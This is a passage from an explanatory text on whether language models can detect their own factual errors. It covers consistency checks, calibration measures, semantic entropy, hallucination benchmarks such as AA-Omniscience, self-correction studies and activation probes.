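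The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Kassner and colleagues also used the rules to derive most of the test's correct answers, so an answer that followed the rules was likely to be marked right. The solver also made some correct answers wrong while making the answers more consistent overall. For example, the model had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and the solver changed the answer because enough weak rules linked these traits to cats.

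*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes a later system that works without the hand-written rules. The system prompts the model to explain each possible answer, then asks it whether each part of the explanation is true. It repeats this to build a network of more than 350 statements per question, and a solver removes the contradictions. In one example, the model had rated as true that both giraffes and spiders give birth to live young, with higher confidence for spiders. Its explanation included the claim that a spider is a rodent. The network also contained statements that counted against the spider answer, and the solver chose giraffes.

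Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points, but the abstract reports only that this did not harm overall accuracy. The two systems used different models and tests, so the results are not directly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that BeliefBank's rules added human knowledge, while the later system had only the model's own statements to compare.

More recent work treats inconsistency mainly as a warning sign. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), a study of 16 models on six sets of questions, found that answers were more likely to be correct if they changed little when the researchers altered the prompt in ways that should not matter. It also describes the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to work out that B is A.

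A model can give the same answer to a question every time and still hold the belief weakly. In an example from *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), a model always answered a question about a vice-president correctly, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% when the prompt included misleading context. Across four models, correct answers held up better if the model also answered related questions coherently. However, a false belief might be just as stable if the model's related answers fit with it.

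A model's beliefs can also change without any contradiction in its answers. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes this in a game of twenty questions, in which the model secretly picks something and the player tries to guess it. Suppose the model starts with a sparrow and has answered that it is an animal and that it can fly. The model could then switch to a bat. Both answers would still be true, so checking them for contradictions would not reveal the switch.

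### When agreement is evidence

*Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song et al., 2024) hypothesizes that "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness". A contradiction in a store guarantees at least one error, but a store without contradictions can still contain errors. In the earlier example of birds with wheels, an entry ruling out wheels on animals could have exposed the mistake. However, if someone swaps the words "moa" and "canary" throughout a consistent set of entries, the canary becomes extinct and wingless, and no search for contradictions within the set can find the mistake, because logical consistency depends only on where the words occur, not on what they refer to.

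Coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, reply with an example from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. In 1946 he asked readers to imagine several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. We might not trust any one of them, but their agreement would be hard to explain unless the story were true.

Agreement between two sources can be strong evidence that they are right, even if each is often wrong. Suppose two sources each independently give the right year for an event 60% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong years. The chance that both are right is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance that both give the same wrong year is 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 100 = 0.0016. If they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.36 ÷ 0.3616, or 99.6%.

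But if the second source copied the first, their agreement adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 60%. If it copies half the time and otherwise works independently, the probability is about 71%, so copying even some of the time can remove much of the benefit.

Each source must also be more reliable than a random guess. If both sources picked a year at random, they would sometimes agree, but the year they agreed on would be no more likely to be right than any other. Agreement can only strengthen evidence that each source already provides. This is a problem for the view that coherence alone can justify beliefs, because the system first needs some reason to think that its sources do better than guessing.

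In practice, sources are often not independent. Two Wikipedia articles may repeat an error from the same book. A language model trained on Wikipedia can't independently confirm what Wikipedia says, and neither can Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, where it has adapted Wikipedia's articles. Sources can also make the same mistake without copying. Two people may both overestimate how many mosquitoes carry malaria after hearing the statement "mosquitoes carry malaria". Checking a single language model's answers against one another is especially unreliable because they all come from the same weights.

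A system needs information about where two statements came from to judge whether they are independent. A truth maintenance system can trace statements to a shared source if someone has recorded that source. A language model's weights contain no such record, so the model cannot look up whether a hundred sentences about moa in its training text came from a hundred examinations of bones or from one.

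## Whether a model knows when it does not know

A language model cannot trace a claim back to the physical evidence for it, but it assigns a probability to every word it writes. If its confidence were reliably low whenever it was wrong, a program could use that to find the model's errors without outside evidence. The model could also decline to answer instead of guessing, which is called abstention.

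### Measuring confidence

A model's calibration is rarely perfect. The usual measure of the gap between its confidence and its results is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) |aₖ − cₖ|

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group a model's answers by similar confidence. They find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and 60% confidence to another 100, of which 50 are right. The gaps are 20 and 10 percentage points, and the groups are the same size, so the ECE is 15 percentage points, or 0.15.

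A different measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the example has 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3,500 pairs and ties in 4,600, so the AUROC is about 0.60. (The 75% figure for CLAIRE, the tool that looks for contradictions in Wikipedia, is a measure of this kind.)

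A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gave 60% confidence to all 200 answers and got 120 right, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5. If it instead gave 99% to the 120 right answers and 98% to the 80 wrong ones, its ECE would be very poor, at about 0.4, but its AUROC would be 1, and anyone who knew to reject answers below 99% could remove every error.

Choosing that cut-off, however, requires comparing the model's confidence with a set of correct answers, as does computing ECE or AUROC. A system that relies on its confidence therefore still needs outside evidence that the confidence is reliable.

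### Where the number comes from

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the words of its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on such questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions were good on questions like those in training but less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

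When a model answers in free text, the probability of the words is a poor guide to the probability of the claim. A model that is sure about the capital of Australia may still divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Long answers also have lower probabilities than short ones because they contain more words.

Another approach is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "90% sure". This works for any answer and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. But the same network generates the number as text, and ordinary pretraining doesn't directly train it to match its stated confidence to how often it is right.

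The remaining approach is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers agree. Because a program draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, an unsure model will tend to give different answers. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies this idea to longer texts. The model writes several more texts from the same prompt, and the method scores each sentence of the original by how well the new ones support it. If the model invented someone's date of birth, the new texts will probably give different dates.

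For short answers, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings. The procedure first groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model can judge. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

In a simple version, p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose that in ten answers to the question about Australia, a model gives "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 1.28, which suggests considerable doubt. Grouping by meaning leaves eight answers for Canberra and two for Sydney, and the entropy falls to 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if each meant something different.

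Sampling several answers takes more compute than asking once, and it only measures how much the answers disagree. Answers from the same weights are not independent evidence (see the section on contradictions).

### Why models guess

A good confidence signal is of little use if the model answers even when its confidence is low. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual way of scoring models encourages this. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers who train and choose models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

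A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points, and the model's answer has probability p of being right, the average gain from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and zero for declining to answer, and deducts k points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering raises its expected score only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. A one-point penalty sets the threshold at 50%, a three-point penalty at 75%, and a nine-point penalty at 90%. Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

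The penalty affects how willing a model is to answer, but it gives the model no information about which answers are wrong. The model that gave 60% confidence to everything would answer all 200 questions if the penalty were one point and none of them if it were three. By declining to answer, it would avoid 80 wrong answers but also lose 120 right ones. Better scoring helps only to the extent that the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, or that training can make it so.

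### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which deducts one point for each wrong answer. The questions cover short, exact facts from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. One question, for example, is about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The answer is 24.8.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models without giving them documents or search tools. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis.

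Let c, p, i and a be the percentages of all questions that fall into those four categories. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

- Accuracy = c
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = c − i

The net score, which the company originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. This is usually much higher than the share of all answers that are wrong.

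As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67) on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page of current results. The difference between the two figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

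Fable 5.2 scored 67. It would have scored 58 if it had given a wrong answer to every question it did not get right, and 79 if it had declined all of those questions. Its score is a little less than halfway between the two, so the model sometimes recognizes when it can't answer correctly, but more often it fails to.

OpenAI's newest models are similar. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Fable 5.2.

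The table compares some leading models from the past year. The figures for wrong answers, and some of the other figures, were calculated from published ones.

| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | by Sept 2026 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
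| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

When Jackson and colleagues published the test in 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. The leading models have since improved greatly. Before testing Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the true gain is probably larger than the table shows.

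Most of that improvement came from the models knowing more. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, the share of right answers more than doubled, but the hallucination rate did not fall. The comparison is rough, since the questions Fable 5.2 does not answer correctly are probably harder than those the older model did not. Still, it provides no evidence that Anthropic's models have become better at recognising the questions they will get wrong.

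Fable 5.1's results show how more knowledge and more guessing can cancel out. In its September report, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions. Compared with Fable 5, it answered another 1.8% of the questions correctly and another 1.8% incorrectly, so its net score did not change. The same would happen if a model answered a few more questions and got half of them right, because the one-point penalty for each wrong answer would cancel the point gained from each right one.

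Google's recent models abstain far more often. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon both have a hallucination rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's rise in the company's overall ranking to fewer hallucinations. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon led AA-Omniscience when Carbon came out in late October, though Fable 5.2 now has the higher net score.

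Carbon is cautious, but it gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.2. At the medium setting, its net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 64, and its hallucination rate is 4%, so its accuracy can be no more than about 66%. If its accuracy were 60%, about 1.6% of its answers would be wrong, for a net score of 58. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 would then give 19 more right answers and about ten more wrong ones. Fable 5.2 would be the better choice if a wrong answer did less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer did good. Carbon might well be better for a doctor checking a dose.

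The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. If Fable 5.2 learned the right answers to all the questions it now declines or gets only partly right, its accuracy would rise to 88% with no new mistakes. But its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, because it would have given a wrong answer to every question it still missed. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

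AA-Omniscience also gives no confidence for each answer, so nobody can compute ECE or AUROC from these results. Carbon could be better at telling which questions it would get wrong, or it could just have a higher confidence threshold for answering. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many of the questions it declined it would have answered correctly.

### What training for confidence teaches

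Developers can train models to judge their own knowledge better. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, then examined what the models had learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so that the test depended on recall.

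Yax and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that accuracy from the question and the options alone, using a small added component that reads the model's internal state. Training adjusted the copy to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the actual accuracy.

Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training questions to test whether a model's skill at predicting its own accuracy would carry over to them. For example, one copy trained on surgery, pharmacology and 16 other medical topics, then had to predict its accuracy in ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease.

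Before training, each model was asked how likely it was to be right. On the test questions, the correlation between the stated number and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it had improved for every model and every set of questions. Part of this large improvement may be because the estimate now came from the added component instead of a stated number.

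The predictions did not always follow accuracy, though. Yax and colleagues also measured each model's consistency on a question:

Consistency = 1 − H / ln M

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

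Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. If that option is right, the model's accuracy is 0.97, and a high prediction is appropriate. If it is wrong, the model's accuracy is only 0.01.

On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions.

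The result was the opposite in arithmetic, where the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The test questions involved multiplying by a one-digit number, and the training questions had included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. The test questions were therefore much more similar to the training questions than ophthalmology questions are to surgery questions.

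Yax and colleagues checked this explanation by testing each trained copy on every set of questions. The predictions of copies trained on arithmetic followed their accuracy in arithmetic, but followed their consistency in medicine and the academic subjects. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more the predictions tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy.

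The copies learned to follow their consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to every subject. They learned to follow their accuracy later, and only for questions like those they had trained on. Yax and colleagues compare the first ability to looking inward at how settled one's own answer is, and the second to an outside observer's knowledge of someone's record, such as knowing that a student usually gets long multiplications wrong.

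The models in the study were small, and none could write out its reasoning before judging itself. Larger models may do better, but Yax and colleagues give a reason to expect the same difficulty in any model trained on text that contains mistakes. When such a model is sure of an answer, its internal state may look the same whether the answer is true or false.

### Errors that a model makes every time

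A model therefore has little chance of detecting an error it makes consistently. Suppose it gives 97% probability to a wrong answer. Its token probability is then high. If a program samples ten answers, there is about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that all ten will be that wrong answer, in which case semantic entropy will be zero. A model trained to predict its own accuracy will probably also be confident, unless it has trained on very similar questions.

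Errors of this kind can easily come from the training text. If most of the text gives the wrong date for the extinction of the moa, a model that learned the text well will repeat that date each time. Facts that have changed are another likely source. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Some answers varied over time, which repeated sampling might catch. But chatbots also sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In such cases, a chatbot could give the same wrong answer every time, and other chatbots could give it too.

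Confidence is still useful for detecting errors caused by missing information. If a person's date of birth was not in a model's training data, the model will probably give different dates when asked again, and low agreement is a good reason to abstain or look the date up. Yax and colleagues also point out that consistency predicts accuracy better in more capable models, because their consistent answers are usually right. But the remaining errors may be harder to find if the model repeats a larger share of them.

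Only one form of confidence caught repeated errors, and it depended on questions from the same area with known correct answers. In arithmetic, a program can generate those questions and compute the answers, so a system could in principle learn where it goes wrong without human help. In medicine, someone else had to supply the correct answers, about 100,000 of them in this study, and what the models learned about their own mistakes did not reliably carry over to other topics.

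## Whether a model can recognise its own wrong answers

A model's confidence forms while it writes an answer. Afterwards, the model can also reread the answer, judge it and revise it. Revising without outside documents, test results or hints is called intrinsic self-correction. The same weights produce both the answer and the judgement, so it is not obvious that rereading should reveal anything the model missed while writing.

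### Why early results looked better than they were

By 2023 several teams had reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) traced much of the improvement to the design of the experiments. In some experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and sent only the wrong answers back for another try.

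Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and gets 60 right. A program then returns the 40 wrong answers, and the model picks at random from the three remaining options for each. It will get about 13 of them right and finish with 73, without recognising any errors itself. If the model had to decide which answers to change, and changed all 100 at random, it would finish with about 13.

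Other experiments compared methods that generated different numbers of answers. When copies of a model debate a question, they write many answers, so the fair comparison is with the most common answer among the same number of separate attempts. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the most common answer worked better than debate. Some experimenters had also left an instruction out of the original request and put it in the request to revise, which made the second answer look like a correction.

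A survey by Kamoi and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no convincing case of models self-correcting through prompting alone, except on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. Models did better with reliable external feedback or after extensive training in correction.

Models are better at finding the error in a solution once they know the solution is wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight open models write their reasoning one step at a time. A judge with the correct answers picked out the wrong solutions. The model then named the first faulty step, and a program had it continue from the step before. This corrected 34% more of the wrong solutions than the same procedure with reasoning written as continuous text. Both versions had the same help from the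 judge, so that help cannot account for the difference.

Samanta and colleagues attribute most earlier failures at self-correction to the step of deciding whether an answer is wrong, which a judge handled in their method. They cite Sutton on the need for verification. Without the judge, their method still matched or beat other self-correction methods, but those methods have a poor record.

Most of this work used mathematics and other reasoning problems, where a model can review its steps. When a model simply recalls a date or a name, there are no steps to review.

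### Recognising a fact before recalling it

People can often pick out a name from a list when they could not have recalled it. Language models show a similar difference, called the generation-verification gap, between how well they produce correct answers and how well they judge proposed ones.

The term also covers cases that have little to do with memory. A completed sudoku is easier to check than to fill in, because the checker can go through the rows and columns. To judge whether Paris is the capital of France, a model can rely only on what training left in its weights. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this factual version of the gap in *The Future of Facts* and suggest it arises partly because judging an answer means choosing between two words, while producing one means getting a whole sequence of words right.

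Researchers invented 150 facts on subjects such as politics, medicine and religion to control what the models had read. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote each fact in ten different ways and trained eight open models, with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, on the sentences. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to say whether some other drug was. The training text contained only plain statements, not questions like these.

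All the models learned to judge the facts before they could recall them. For a while, a model could confirm the right drug and reject the wrong one much more often than chance, but could almost never name the drug when asked for a cure. The gap usually closed with more training, though it never did for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss could fall steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have seen the gap open or close.

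Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts to see what they would forget. The models' recall of the invented facts collapsed quickly. Their ability to judge those facts declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

A model can hold enough information to reject a wrong answer but not enough to produce the right one. This helps self-checking most when the model has partly learned or partly forgotten a fact. The advantage shrinks as the model learns the fact thoroughly, and it does not exist for facts the model has barely been trained on.

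### When the right answer changes

In the next experiment, after the models had learned that Hoibalbali was the cure, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every sentence to name a different drug and continued training. When asked for a cure, the models then named the new drug and almost never the old one. But they still answered yes when asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and also answered yes for the new drug.

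This is because none of the new sentences stated that the old drug did not work. Training made the new name a more likely answer, but it included no negative examples (statements marked as false) to make the model reject the old one. Most real updates also lack negative examples. For example, a news report that names the new prime minister seldom adds that the previous one no longer holds the office.

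A program could detect that the model had accepted two cures if it had a rule that only one could be right and queried the model about both. The conflict would not show which answer is current, which is the problem described in the section on contradictions.

Large commercial models show a weaker form of the same confusion. Davidson and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American chart of popular songs. They gave the models a song, a chart position and a week, and some of the combinations were false. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting another song from the top ten. The difference was largest for neighbouring weeks and faded when the weeks were about five apart. GPT 5.4 was more easily misled by songs from earlier weeks than from later ones.

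### A disputed basketball score

The same study also tested commercial models for this gap, using closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write a great deal about share prices, less about individual games and very little about old lottery draws. For the most obscure events, the models could neither recall the answer nor judge whether a given answer was right. For better-covered events, they could judge an answer but often not recall it. They could do both for the best-covered events, but not for any year of lottery numbers.

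Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it gives the right one about 50% of the time. They could instead ask it to judge each of their scores. On games from this period, it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, so it wrongly rejected 20% of true scores and wrongly accepted 12% of false ones. Multiplying these gives four outcomes:

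- It accepts only Alice's score: 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4%
- It accepts only Bob's score: 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%
- It accepts both: 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6%
- It accepts neither: 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6%

When the model accepts exactly one score, that score is therefore right about 97% of the time, but Alice and Bob get no decision in 27% of cases. The calculation assumes that the two verdicts are independent. If they are not, the model could accept only Alice's score in 68% to 80% of cases, and only Bob's in 0% to 12%.

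The example suits the model, because one of the two scores is always wrong. In general, the value of its verdicts depends on how often people bring it false claims. If that share is α, the model accepts true claims at rate A and rejects false ones at rate R, then the share of its verdicts that are correct is

V = (1 − α)A + αR

If half the scores are false, V is 84%, well above the 50% from always saying yes. But if people propose the right score nine times out of ten, V is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 81%, which is below the 90% from always saying yes. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the better constant answer, always yes or always no, before they call a model a useful judge.

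Giving the models more time to reason did not close the gap, and it made no meaningful difference to how often they recalled the right answer or to the overall quality of their verdicts. OpenAI's models became more likely to accept claims, both true and false, while Google's became less prone to say yes. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because longer reasoning can help a model work out a sum but can't recover a forgotten fact, such as the score of a game.

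A model from another company is not a fully independent judge either. On questions about share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored above 90%, but they both got the same question wrong more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study and probably recall more of these records. The experiment on invented facts also added the facts after pretraining, in short and unusually clear sentences. Davidson and colleagues expect better training data to narrow the gap.

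### Judging its own answers

Alice and Bob supplied the scores for GPT 5.4 to judge. A system that works without people has to generate its own candidates, and its wrong answers will be the ones its weights make likely.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, could recognise its own wrong answers. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and gave its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and had it answer the question again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

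This gain is small, but it is a real case of intrinsic self-correction on facts. The resampling that inflated earlier results cannot explain it, because the model always chose the most probable next token and would have given the same answer if asked the same question again in the same words. No one told the model which answers were wrong, either.

The verdicts themselves were lenient. The model approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, that works out as follows:

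| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

Of the 907 answers the model approved, 167 (about 18%) were wrong. Before the check, 24.5% were wrong, so approval makes an answer only slightly more likely to be right. Rejection is much more informative, since 78 of the 93 rejected answers (84%) were wrong. If developers trained the model on the answers it had approved, a practice covered later, nearly one in five of its training examples would be wrong.

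The same figures show why accuracy rose so little. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved, or about 121 of the 245 in total. About a third of those changes, roughly 40, produced the right answer. The model also changed a few right answers to wrong ones, so the net gain was 37.

The model was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not written. Kumaran and colleagues report its performance with two standard measures:

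d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers the model approves, F is the share of wrong answers it approves, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A larger d′ means the model separates right from wrong better, and a more negative c means it has a stronger tendency to say yes. For the model's own answers, d′ was 1.67. For plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers, d′ was 2.57 and c was −0.78, which imply that the model approved about 31% of them. For unrelated wrong answers, the share approved was below 1%.

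Part of this difference probably arises because a model's own errors fall on questions it could not answer, while the researchers could attach a wrong answer to any question, including ones the model could easily answer. Whatever the cause, a test with planted errors will make a model look better at checking its own answers than it is.

### Why a second look can work at all

Kumaran and colleagues explain the gain with an idea from the study of human decisions. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" because it gives that answer the highest probability. In a first-order account of confidence, the same probabilities also determine the model's verdict on its answer, so it would always approve "Sydney". In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer, much as someone can fail to recall a name and still see that a suggested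 one is wrong.

If the second account is right, a model's verdicts should depend on something other than the probabilities of its words. This was the case for Gemma. Word probabilities did not predict which of its wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48, where 0.5 is chance), but the confidence it had stated earlier predicted this fairly well (0.74).

Kumaran and colleagues then looked for the evaluation inside the network, in its activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes each token. They examined the activations at the line break straight after the answer, where the network can draw on the question and the answer but not on the later request to check. A simple program that read these activations could still predict the model's later verdict on its wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.96, so the model had in effect evaluated its answer before anyone asked it to.

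Another experiment tested whether this signal affects the verdict. The researchers scrambled the answer in the prompt, which removed nearly all of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the signal from only the line break did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

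These results are strong evidence for a separate evaluation, but the figure of 0.96 measures how well the activations predict the model's stated assessment of its answer, not whether the answer is right. The model's stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, about the same as the word probabilities at 0.76. The activations also weakly predicted which changed answers would be right, at 0.61, while nothing in the model's output did.

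A model evaluates its answer with the same weights that produced it, so it will probably miss errors that it makes every time, as the models that Yax and colleagues trained often did.

### Reading errors from a model's activations

The program that predicted Gemma's verdicts is an example of a probe, a small program trained to read some property from a network's activations. If a probe could read whether an answer is true, a system could use it to check answers without relying on what the model says about them. A simple probe computes

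p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The classifier learns w and b from examples already labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, were among the first to do this, with a small classifier that told true statements from false ones 60–80% of the time.

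Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do without the marks in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to minimise

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are its estimates for the two versions. The left-hand term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The other term stops the probe from giving 50% to everything.

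Like all consistency tests, this one cannot show which statements are true. A probe that passes it perfectly would pass equally well with every verdict reversed, so someone still has to specify which end of the scale means "true". The probe may also detect a property other than truth that differs between a statement and its opposite, such as whether most people would agree with it.

Recent probes are again trained on marked examples. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces one called Gnosis, which has about 5 million weights of its own. It uses activations from the whole answer and the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. On trivia questions, Gnosis separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89, depending on the model, compared with 0.63 to 0.79 for the average probability of the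 words. Its AUROC was higher on competition mathematics, at 0.85 to 0.96, and lower on academic questions of a kind it had not trained on, at 0.74 to 0.82.

Training Gnosis for a model with 20 billion weights cost about $25, and it adds almost no time to each answer. It can often predict failure from the first 40% of an answer, so a system could stop early and try something else. A probe trained on one small model also worked on larger models in the same family.

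*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task of judging single claims from any source, including people and other models. Its probe, INTRA, combines estimates from the middle layers of a network. The paper compares 18 methods on nine collections of claims, using three small models.

Averaged over the models, the INTRA probe had an AUROC of 0.73. Asking the model to rate the claim in words gave 0.72 and took much more computation, while letting it read web search results first gave 0.78. The much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.84 without searching, which suggests that knowing more helps more than reading a small model's activations well. Most of the probes beat even GPT-4.1 on claims like those in their training data, but not on other claims.

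Both probes depend on answer keys. Ghasemabadi and Niu used a program to mark answers against the known solutions to about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. They describe their method as working "without external supervision", which is accurate only in that nobody marked answers by hand. Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained INTRA on questions with known answers.

A probe is the kind of checker that Sutton allows people to build, but unlike the robot's sitting test, it gets no new evidence about the claim. It has learned what a particular model's activations tend to look like when the model is wrong, and it becomes less reliable the more a claim differs from those with known answers.

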